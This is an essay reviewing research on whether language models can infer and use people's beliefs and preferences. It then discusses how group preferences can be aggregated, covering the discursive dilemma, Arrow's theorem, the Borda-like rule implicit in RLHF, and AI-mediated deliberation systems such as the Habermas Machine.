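In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that the early OpenAI models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief tasks like the Sally–Anne test. According to *ToMBench* (2024), this suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in language models. Tomer Ullman then found that the models failed when the stories were trivially altered. For example, Anne might move Sally's marble to a glass box, where Sally would see it as soon as she came back. A model that has only learned how such stories usually end will still predict that Sally looks in the basket. Critics compared the models to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his questioner's posture.

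*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes Kosinski's argument that either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists need to rethink the tests. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues gave models and people the same set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs and hints but had trouble recognising a faux pas. Other researchers wrote a program, ExploreToM, that searched for stories models would find hard. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored slightly above chance on these stories, and training a model on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points.

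### Using what someone believes

Most of these tests only measure whether a model can tell what a character believes, but an assistant also has to use that information. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which someone is unaware of something important. In one, the crisps in a can of Pringles are mouldy, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the till. The researchers asked 21 models whether Mary knew about the mould, whether she would pay for the can or report the mould, and, once she had paid, whether that was reasonable.

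The strongest models, including GPT-5, answered more than 95 per cent of the questions about awareness correctly. GPT-5 and several others scored at least 30 percentage points lower on predicting what the person would do. Only o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored above 80 per cent on the prediction questions. GPT-3.5 scored 7.6 per cent on them, when guessing would have scored 50. It nearly always predicted that people would act on facts they could not have known, the same mistake made by the child who points to the box.

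Some of this failure is easy to repair. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave the same stories to three small open models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, recognised what characters knew 99.4 per cent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 per cent of the time. Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2 per cent. Reminders and worked examples helped less when beliefs changed during a story. On one such benchmark, the best method raised the same model's score from 19.7 to only 32.6 per cent. This is a concern for anyone who expects AI to keep up with people whose views change, though much stronger models were available.

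A model can correctly infer what a person wants and still not use that information. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) describes a negotiation in which a model correctly infers that its partner wants firewood and then offers water. When the instructions tell it to consider what the partner wants, it makes a sensible offer. Shear's distinction between failing to infer a goal and having a competing goal doesn't cover this kind of failure, because the model knows what the person wants and has nothing else to pursue.

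Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind and the ability to adapt to them *functional* theory of mind. They measure the functional kind by regret, which is how much an agent loses by failing to give the best response to its actual partner:

$$\Delta=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r^*_t-r_t\right)$$

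In one experiment, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner that made the same move every time. A win earned one point and a loss cost one. Llama-2 70B predicted the partner's next move correctly 97 per cent of the time. Yet its regret, the difference between what the best response to that partner would have earned and what the model earned, was 0.97 points per round, about the same as for random play. A simple learning program with no language model had a regret of 0.08. Random play is sensible against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but against this partner it made no use of the model's accurate predictions.

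A version of DeepSeek-R1, a newer model than Llama-2 that was trained to reason before answering, had a regret of just 0.07 against the same kind of partner. But it predicted the partner's moves correctly only 64 per cent of the time, so a model can also act well without accurately predicting what its partner will do. When partners reacted to its moves, it did well in one of three games and badly in the other two.

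### Newer models in more active tests

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) moved the test into a simulated house. A few agents must arrange objects, but each can enter only some rooms, knows things the others don't, and can send only a few messages. Seven models tried each task three times. On the harder of two sets of tasks, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although on average the models correctly answered 45 per cent of the questions about what their partners knew. In one failure, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed but told them only after they had put the object on the wrong one.

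This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a program wrote the tasks from examples, and 90 per cent of the examples for the harder set were tasks that models had already failed. The share was 80 per cent for the standard set, where the pattern was different. Google's Gemini-Flash succeeded in 42.5 per cent of its attempts at the standard tasks but answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly.

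*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) reverses the Sally–Anne test. The researchers put the AI inside the scenario and told it what the characters should end up believing. It could move objects and send characters from room to room, but it couldn't persuade them by talking. To give Sally a false belief about where her marble was, for instance, the AI had to send her out of the room before moving the marble. Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 tasks each. The researchers also turned every task into a story with questions, to compare performing the task with answering questions about it. The percentages below come from their counts for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs.

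| Model | Answered the questions about the story | Brought the beliefs about |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |

GPT-5 was the only model to outperform the people, and it was about as good at acting as at answering questions. In 74 tasks it produced the right beliefs but failed the questions about the matching story. Like the people, all the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. The ability to produce beliefs in others would be as useful for deceiving as for teaching. The tasks were simpler than real life, since the characters always went where the AI sent them. The human sample was also small and consisted of paid online volunteers who had passed two easy screening tasks.

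In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two copies of a model must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each player has a profession. Suppose one is a baker and the other a florist, and the words are "bread", "tulip", "wedding" and "house". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "wedding". If only the baker knows, the baker should choose "tulip", because the florist has no reason to think of bread. If neither knows, the best choice is "house", which is unrelated to either profession.

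The researchers ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of them, nearly always chose the expected word when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most models did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of the games where just one player knew. When neither knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless instructed to think about what the other player knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists, which may have helped it, since the game depends on which words seem related.

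GPT-5 did much worse at predicting what Mary would do than at saying what she knew, but it showed no such gap in the study by Slater and colleagues. This may be because the instructions in that study stated the goal in terms of beliefs, which indicated that beliefs mattered. Mary's story contains no such hint, but the reminders that helped the small models, the negotiator and Gemini 3.1 Pro all included one. The better models may usually be able to work out what someone believes but don't always recognise when they need to. For an assistant, a standing instruction to consider what people know would be an easy partial remedy.

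Scores on the older question-and-answer tests are now hard to interpret. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks in the autumn of 2026. GPT-5.6-Luna averaged 70.9 per cent and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 65.4 per cent, while GPT-3.5, which is several years older, averaged 71.6 per cent. It seems unlikely that GPT-3.5 understands people as well as its successors do. The researchers asked the models to return only the label of an answer, which may hide what the newer ones can do when they reason first. Scores also depend heavily on how a test is run. GPT-3.5 scored 24 per cent on SimpleToM when Gu and colleagues tested it, but 55 per cent when Chung and colleagues used their own instructions and a selection of the questions. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies, so the failures reported here don't reliably show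 what AI can't do.

### Predicting the average person

Real people are a better test than fictional characters of whether a model knows what people value, because a character's beliefs are whatever the author chooses. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. 555 Americans each rated the appropriateness of 50 scenarios from 0 to 9, and each scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average ratings.

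GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings and were closer to those averages than the ratings of any of the 555 people. In a second round, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer than 98.7 per cent of the people, GPT-5 closer than 97.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 96 per cent. Some errors were large. GPT-4.5 predicted an average rating of 2.7 for reading in church, but the actual average was 6.4. The models also tended to make the same errors, so comparing their answers would miss some of them.

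The comparison favours the models, because they were predicting the average while the people were giving their own ratings. Someone who gives reading in church a 9 is 2.6 points from the average, but she may know that others are stricter. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a report of what one's society accepts, so both were estimating the same thing. That is plausible for belching at a family dinner, but less so for praying aloud on a bus, where people may know the norm and reject it. The comparison would have been fairer if the people had also guessed the average. Even so, the models' estimates were impressively accurate, and nobody had to derive these norms from behaviour by inverse planning.

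Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur specifically to predict people, and published it in *Nature* in 2025. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they made it by further training Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. Centaur predicted the decisions of some participants well, and its makers proposed it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, a single theory of everything the mind does.

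*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur provides no mechanism for how people think, and it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, even data unrelated to people. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) also disputes that models like Centaur are general across domains. The missing mechanism matters to alignment because, as Christiano pointed out, even perfect prediction doesn't separate what people want from their mistakes. Whether Centaur counts as a theory of cognition matters to psychologists but hardly at all to alignment.

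Making a model more useful to people may also make it worse at predicting them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that researchers used a later benchmark, Psych-201, to show that post-training makes models from several families match human behaviour less well. Post-training is the stage that turns a model which continues text into a helpful assistant. Assistants may still understand people just as well, since a good assistant shouldn't reproduce its users' mistakes, but an assistant's own choices are a poor guide to what its users would choose.

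### Predicting a particular person

A "digital twin" is a language model meant to answer questions as a particular person would, using information about that person. Much of this work uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset from a four-wave survey of 2,058 Americans that covered personality, reasoning, economic preferences and many other topics. In the usual test, described in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), the model is given a person's answers to 500 questions and predicts their answers to 88 others across 17 tasks.

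*Synthetic Personalities* reports that the twins had an accuracy of about 0.72. People don't give quite the same answers when asked twice, and the twins scored 0.88 relative to people's own consistency. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of about 0.82 (0.72 / 0.88), so the twins seem close to the best that anyone could do.

But a model can reach high accuracy without using any information about the individual. If 72 per cent of the union's members would accept the pay offer, a model that predicted "accept" for every member would be right 72 per cent of the time, but it couldn't identify anyone who would refuse. To test how well a twin models a particular person, we have to check whether it can distinguish her from other people.

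*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measures, for each question, whether the people with higher answers are also the people whose digital twins gave higher answers. Detailed personal information helped, but the correlation was still modest, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. An earlier study had reported a much higher figure because it calculated the correlation across questions for each person. By that method, a twin can score well just by giving the most common answer to each question. If nearly every member of a group wants higher pay and nearly none wants shorter holidays, one standard set of answers will correlate well with almost every member's answers, even though it contains no information about how they differ.

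*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) reached a similar conclusion about personality. It tested whether models could fill in a personality questionnaire as a given person would, using either text the person had written or a profile of their traits. Many models stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. This can keep the average error low, because most people are near the average, but it gives inaccurate predictions for people with unusually high or low scores on a trait. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

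In these studies, models predict average opinion much better than a particular person's answer. The measures differ too much to quantify the gap exactly. Any predictor would show some of this gap, because individual quirks cancel out in an average and people answer inconsistently.

How much this matters for premise 1, that alignment requires an accurate model of what people value, depends on whose values the system must get right. The system mostly needs to know what people have in common if it is to avoid disasters that nearly everyone would hate, or behave acceptably among strangers. Current models already seem fairly good at that. But an assistant acting for one member of the union needs to know where she differs from the others. A model that drifts towards the average will be most wrong about members with unusual views. For example, it might assume that a member doesn't object to software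 writing the strike notice because most members don't object.

The digital-twin tests measure how well a model can predict a person's questionnaire answers from her old ones. They don't let the model ask her questions, as an assistant could in conversation. Even a model with a perfect score would still face the problem from the previous section of telling her values from her mistakes.

### Keeping track of what both sides know

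To correct its model of a person through conversation, an assistant has to keep track of the conversation. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that language models can't do this reliably. His argument is based on common ground, the linguists' term for what two speakers both take for granted, including what each knows about the other's mind. When one person says "he will come", the other knows who "he" is because both know that Fred is the only man in sight. Each remark adds to the common ground, and the speakers correct each other when their versions of it differ.

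Worden thinks that a common ground consists of stable facts, while language models have only patterns of words. The models learned these patterns from people who shared a common ground, so they appear to share one too. But a model may switch between sets of assumptions mid-sentence if the result sounds acceptable. He thinks models hallucinate, or confidently invent facts, for the same reason. His own program represents common ground explicitly, using conventional software and no neural network.

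This is partly a dispute about words. If a model consistently uses "the offer" to mean the employer's latest offer, whether we say the model holds a fact or has learned a pattern makes little practical difference. Worden's argument that models have no facts also assumes that patterns of words can't represent facts, which is the point in question. But his prediction that models will lose track of what both sides know is about behaviour, and it matters for alignment. If the employer improves its offer on Tuesday and the general secretary tells the assistant, but the assistant goes back to the old figures on Thursday, it will mislead members however well it understands them.

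The evidence on this prediction is mixed. Rocca and colleagues found that a main cause of failed coordination in the word game was confusion between what one player knew and what both knew, which is the sort of error Worden expects. But Gemini 3.1 Pro distinguished the two in most conditions, even though it is a neural network with no separate module for common ground. Each game lasted only one turn, so the results are only weak evidence about whether a model can do this over weeks of conversation.

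Developers can also let users correct what a system has recorded about them. The workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, include a paper by Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel on SAMI, a system that introduces students on a large online course to one another. SAMI has served more than 11,000 users, who often asked to make such corrections. In the researchers' example, a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and the system records Seoul as her home. Their proposed design depends on her noticing the mistake, but it then finds the step that went wrong, changes the entry and tells her what it has changed. It uses a language model to process language but keeps its knowledge in an explicit store, much as Worden recommends.

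### Whether any of this is theory of mind

Some researchers doubt that any test score could show that a language model has theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish between matching people's behaviour and matching the computations that produce it. Most tests measure only behaviour. They argue that theory of mind is so general that nobody will ever write a test for every behaviour it makes possible. Researchers also disagree about what they are looking for. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the editors describe a "ravine" between how scientists and engineers understand theory of mind, and suggest that AI may not need to copy the human version.

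Whether this ability is called theory of mind matters very little for alignment. If an assistant reliably works out what people believe and want, and uses that knowledge well, they lose nothing if it does so differently from a human brain. Riemer and colleagues take this view of prediction, saying that if a system predicts well, it makes no practical difference whether it contains an explicit model of anyone's mind.

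How a system reaches its answers still matters in new situations, because a shortcut that works in every tested situation can fail elsewhere, as Ullman's altered stories showed. Researchers have begun to look inside models for something better than a shortcut. Li and colleagues recorded the activity of a small model's early layers while it read a negotiation, then fed that activity into a second copy of the model. The copy could identify what the negotiators wanted about as often as the model normally could, which was only around 40 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the first model had inferred what they wanted, because early layers also carry much of the original text, and the copy may have made the inference itself.

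Slater and colleagues tested people and GPT-5 on the same tasks in five settings, including a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception. People did about equally well in all five, while GPT-5's success varied considerably more. Someone who understands how a colleague could be mistaken in a hospital will also understand it at a wedding. If an AI's understanding depends on the setting, its makers can't assume that an assistant that reads members correctly in a pay dispute will also do so in one about redundancies.

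## What it means for a group to want something

Suppose the union's assistant had a perfect model of all forty thousand members, including what each believes about the pay offer, what each wants from it, and which of their choices are mistakes. Head office has told the assistant to do what the union wants, but even with this model it would have to work out what that means.

"What the union wants" could mean a summary of its members' attitudes, such as the share who would accept the offer today. It could mean the result of the union's decision procedure, which is a ballot under the rulebook. Or it could mean a goal the union holds as a group agent, which is a group organised so that it can hold beliefs and goals and act on them. For example, the union may have defended a national pay scale for thirty years, in negotiations and in court, and promised other unions that it will keep doing so.

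A union's survey, its ballot and its long-standing goal can point in different directions. A survey might find that 55 per cent of members favour a pay offer, but members might still reject it in the ballot because opponents are more likely to vote. And if the offer breaks with the national pay scale, accepting it would abandon the union's long-standing goal, whatever the survey and the ballot show. Some AI research deals only with summarising people's views. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads texts by a person or a group and scores how strongly they express each of a list of values. Such a profile could help someone write a speech to the members, but it wouldn't settle whether to sign the agreement.

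### Why groups seem to have minds

People easily switch between these meanings, perhaps because they think about groups much as they do about individuals. *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, a brain-imaging study, found that regions associated with theory of mind were just as active when people thought about group agents as when they thought about individuals. People don't do this with every group. According to *Attributing Mind to Groups and Their Members on Two Dimensions*, they may first need to see the group as a single unit, for example because its members are alike or share a goal. Otherwise they talk about the members, saying for example that a company's workers are suffering rather than that the company is.

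Members of a group can also ascribe a single mental state to the whole group, themselves included. Shteynberg, Hirsh and colleagues call this ability "theory of collective mind" in their paper *Theory of collective mind*. It tracks what people have in common, whereas the Sally–Anne test is about keeping two people's views apart. Thinking as a "we" also saves effort. If two strikers plan to meet at the gate, each can think "we know the plan" instead of having to know that the other knows it, that the other knows they know it, and so on without end.

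Shteynberg and colleagues point out that such a representation can be wrong. A member at a packed rally may be certain that "we" will never accept the offer, even though most members who stayed home would accept it. An AI assistant has the further difficulty of having to picture this "we" from outside the group. It has also learned from people who write "the union wants" without saying which meaning they intend.

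### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Suppose three members of the union's executive must decide whether to recommend a strike. They agree that they should do so only if the employer can afford a better offer (*p*) and a strike would force it to make one (*q*).

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Bill | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Carol | rejects | accepts | rejects |
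| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each member's views are consistent. But if the executive goes by majority vote, it believes that the employer can afford more and that a strike would work, yet denies that both are true. It recommends a strike if it votes on the two reasons and draws the conclusion from them, but not if it votes on the conclusion directly.

This is the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts with several judges, where a defendant could be liable or not depending on whether the court counted votes on the separate issues or on the verdict. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme example from a worker-owned company, where three workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is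 bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each condition has a two-to-one majority in its favour. If the company follows the majority on each condition, it will make a sacrifice that none of the three supports, and an assistant that correctly predicted every worker's opinion of the sacrifice would get the company's decision wrong.

Majority voting isn't the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining judgments on connected questions like these can meet all of the following conditions:

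- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are rational.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which view.
- **Systematicity:** the group's view on each proposition depends only on the members' views on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality:** the group takes a view on every question, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts.

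The proof for three members is short. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters determines whether the executive accepts a proposition. In the table, *p*, *q* and "not both" have two supporters each, so the executive must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, it must accept "*p* and *q*", because it has to take a view and has not accepted "not both". But "*p* and *q*" implies *p*, which it has not accepted.

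Real institutions therefore give something up. Companies tend to give up anonymity, because their directors have the authority to keep the company's positions consistent, subject to a revolt by shareholders. A committee that votes on the reasons and derives the conclusion gives up systematicity, and its members then have to agree on which propositions are the reasons. Bodies that require unanimity avoid contradiction but often have no view. A group with *k* propositions to decide can also avoid contradiction by accepting only those supported by more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members. For the three propositions in the table, that is more than two thirds, so Amina, Bill and Carol's executive would have no position on any of them.

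Groups can also try to avoid the problem through discussion, which amounts to giving up universal domain. This can work without full agreement if the members can stand in a single line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are at one end and all the opponents at the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle member on every proposition, and her views are consistent. A union whose members disagree only about how militant to be would avoid the problem. Amina, Bill and Carol can't form such a line, because each of them is alone on one proposition and would have to stand at one of the two ends.

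Any group that claims to pursue a purpose will sooner or later have to reconcile a new decision with its earlier ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. It can't just ask its members what they think of cuts, because its earlier decisions mean it must either make the cuts or revise something it has already announced. When a group keeps its decisions consistent like this, it makes sense to call it an agent with goals of its own. But those goals depend on its rules and past decisions as well as on what its members want now.

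### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved a similar result about preferences. Suppose the executive can accept the offer, go back to talks, or strike. Amina ranks the options in that order. Bill prefers talks, then a strike, then acceptance. Carol prefers a strike, then acceptance, then talks. Two of the three prefer accepting to talking, two prefer talking to striking, and two prefer striking to accepting, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

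If the chair puts two of the options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Whoever sets the order of votes therefore decides the outcome, even though every vote is fair and everyone votes sincerely.

Arrow asked whether some other procedure would do better. He showed that no procedure can meet five conditions when there are at least three options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. The procedure must accept any combination of individual rankings, and it must always produce a group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, so must the group. No single member's preferences may always prevail. The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how members rank those two, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A follow-up paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: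 two impossibility results compared*, explains that Arrow's theorem and List and Pettit's are related, but neither follows trivially from the other.

It seems too strong to conclude, as some political theorists do following William Riker, that "the will of the people" is an illusion. Arrow described his conditions as "value judgments", and many of his critics think a reasonable procedure doesn't have to satisfy them all. He also limited procedures to using the order in which people rank options, because he thought it made no sense to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Procedures that use grades or scores can avoid his result. A yes-or-no ballot also avoids it because it has only two options, though someone has to choose them.

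The theorems establish that members' attitudes alone don't determine what the group wants. Several reasonable procedures can give different answers from the same attitudes, so even a perfect model of every member can't settle what the group wants until someone has chosen a procedure.

### The voting rule inside AI training

AI developers have already chosen one, often without meaning to. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually treats disagreement between raters as noise around a single correct judgment. When the raters really do disagree, the training combines their preferences by a rule close to one that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. The Borda score of an answer *y* is

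$$\mathrm{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

The Borda score of *y* is the probability that a random rater prefers *y* to a random alternative *y′*. With unlimited data and a scoring model that can give each answer any score, the standard training method ranks answers exactly by their Borda scores.

If 60 per cent of raters prefer a blunt answer about the pay offer to a cautious one, and the rest prefer the cautious one, the blunt answer wins. The result changes if we add a clumsier copy of the cautious answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. The blunt answer beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so it scores 0.6. The cautious answer beats the blunt one 40 per cent of the time and its own copy every time, so it averages 0.7 and wins, although nobody has changed their mind about either answer. Language models produce near-copies all the time, so this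 is a practical problem as well as a breach of Arrow's independence condition.

Many developers first replace each set of conflicting ratings with the majority's choice. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which counts how many majority contests each answer wins, and in this example the blunt answer wins again. So a step that looks like tidying the data can decide which group of raters has its preference adopted. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) aptly calls the training objective a "hidden ballot box". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that a system trained on ratings from an unrepresentative group of contractors doesn't learn society's preferences. Researchers are now comparing training methods by which of these conditions they satisfy, as in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), but they still have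 to decide which conditions matter.

### Missing knowledge or a moral choice

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into a technical problem, how to encode values in an AI so that it reliably does what it should, and a normative one, which values it would be right to encode. Choosing a procedure for a group is mostly a normative problem, since an assistant could know everything about the members and still not know whether to follow the survey or the ballot. Gabriel also argues that the two problems are interrelated. The Borda example supports this, because an engineer who picks a training objective for technical reasons also picks a voting rule.

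Someone who thinks that alignment is mainly about modelling people could reply that a perfect model of the members includes their views about procedures. This is a good reply when nearly all the members accept the rulebook, because then what the union wants is, for most purposes, whatever the rulebook produces, and the assistant only has to read it and predict the ballot. In many organisations, members do agree about the rules, far more than about anything else.

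The reply fails when members disagree about the procedure, since the assistant would then need a procedure for choosing procedures. It also fails when the dispute is about who belongs to the group. Suppose the cleaners, whom the pay offer leaves out, work for a contractor and have no vote. If the assistant asks the members whether the cleaners should have a vote, it has already excluded the cleaners from that decision. Humanity as a whole has no rulebook, and nobody has settled whether future people count as members.

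So the first half of premise 2, that the values that matter belong largely to groups, does make alignment harder. But much of the extra difficulty is about fairness, and better theory of mind wouldn't remove it.

### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to build a system that finds what a group can agree on. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five.

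Each participant privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote many candidate statements for the group. A second model predicted how each participant would rank them, and the system used these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election. The voting rule prevented near-copies of a statement from skewing the result. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner, and received revised versions.

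In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant trained for the task and offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. This is a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators, but the machine produced its statements in seconds rather than minutes. Participants also agreed more with the machine's statements, even after the researchers adjusted for their greater length.

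The groups also became less divided. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, grew by about eight points on average. It didn't grow among people who only read and rated one another's opinions. The machine's statements also reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of the divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms.

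Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. They found some evidence that opinion moved in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent, but views on Brexit didn't move.

These results show that an AI can predict individual preferences well enough to be useful to a small group. They don't show that it discovered what the group already wanted, because the process changed what some of the members thought, and the outcome also depended on the choice of voting rule. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the rule is separate from the predictions, so designers could change it without changing them, for instance to give minorities more weight. The rules tested in an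 earlier version of the system ranged from one that weighted everyone equally to one that counted only the most dissatisfied person.

Critics have mostly objected to its purpose. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that a system that optimises for it may undermine people's freedom to reason together. Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's training data, targets and voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. A post on the Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* blog page argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate. This design largely leaves those relationships out, because participants never talk to one another.

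Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated the first objection. They suggested that people may endorse a statement because it records their disagreement fairly, rather than because they all hold the view it expresses. Recording disagreement fairly is a real achievement, but it would be of limited use to a union that has to decide whether to strike.

The 2026 paper warns that a statement designed to please thousands of people might be short and bland, and would be hard to check against all their opinions. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, then combining the results in two more rounds. People could check each step, but the grouping could affect the result. If a simple majority decided every round, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 people. A search for common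 ground should do better, but the designers would still have to decide how to group people.

### Sending an AI to the meeting

The Habermas Machine requires people to take part themselves. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and then writes opinions and ranks proposed statements for them. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates among 159 agents.

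The agents sounded too much alike. On a measure of similarity where identical texts score 1, opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes on a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own default view was influencing the opinions, which would fit the digital twins' tendency to drift towards the average.

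*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that groups of models re-enacting human discussions reached more agreement than the people had. It warns that such simulations can't show whether a minority view would have survived. This is a serious fault for a union, because the assistant might report that the members will unite behind the offer when a large minority would walk out.

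Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement from the same opinions. The site's own method, in which agents propose statements and vote on them, represented the agents best, but its statements were rather vague. A single model told to be specific wrote the most practical statements, and the researchers conclude that designers have to trade representation against practicality. The evidence for this is not very firm, because the two AI models used as judges gave sharply different ratings to the specific statements. One rated them as representing the agents better than a standard summary in 26 per cent of comparisons, the other in 87 per cent.

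Users could correct anything their agent had written, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent on the site ever revised one. Nothing on the site showed whether a revision meant that the agent had misrepresented the user or that the user had changed their mind. An assistant that speaks for union members would need to know which had happened, because only a misrepresentation casts doubt on everything else it has said for that member.

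### Living together without agreeing

All these systems are designed to find something that a group can endorse together. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often the wrong goal. They say much alignment research assumes an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. They reject this axiom and treat lasting disagreement as normal in a society.

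On this view, practical arrangements such as traffic laws, courts, property rules and habits of compromise hold people together even when they don't share values. Someone who loses a court case may accept the ruling because she thinks the process was valid. Others obey rules out of self-interest or habit, or because the state will make them. Leibo and colleagues compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image they take from the philosopher Richard Rorty. One of their examples of a patch is a trade union that enforces strike discipline. Instead of asking how to align AI with human values, they would ask, "How can we live together?" They want an AI to fit its behaviour to the setting, let communities adapt it to their own norms, keep adjusting as those norms change, and answer to many centres of authority instead of one.

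The Habermas Machine results fit this view fairly well. People moved closer together on some questions, so disagreement isn't always permanent, but they moved only modestly, and not at all on Brexit. Leibo and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that the standards by which people settle facts depend on culture as much as any other norm does, but their practical advice doesn't depend on this claim. For example, a union can believe there is a true figure for what the employer can afford and still need a ballot to decide what to do about it.

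If they are right, an assistant can often serve a group without finding out what the group wants in any deep sense. Members who disagree about the offer can stay in one union because they all accept the ballot. The assistant can follow the rulebook, report the result and help both sides make their case. This requires information about the union's conventions, which are easier to observe than the values of forty thousand members. Strimling and colleagues' study suggests that current models have good information about the common norms of American life, though it didn't test the norms of particular organisations.

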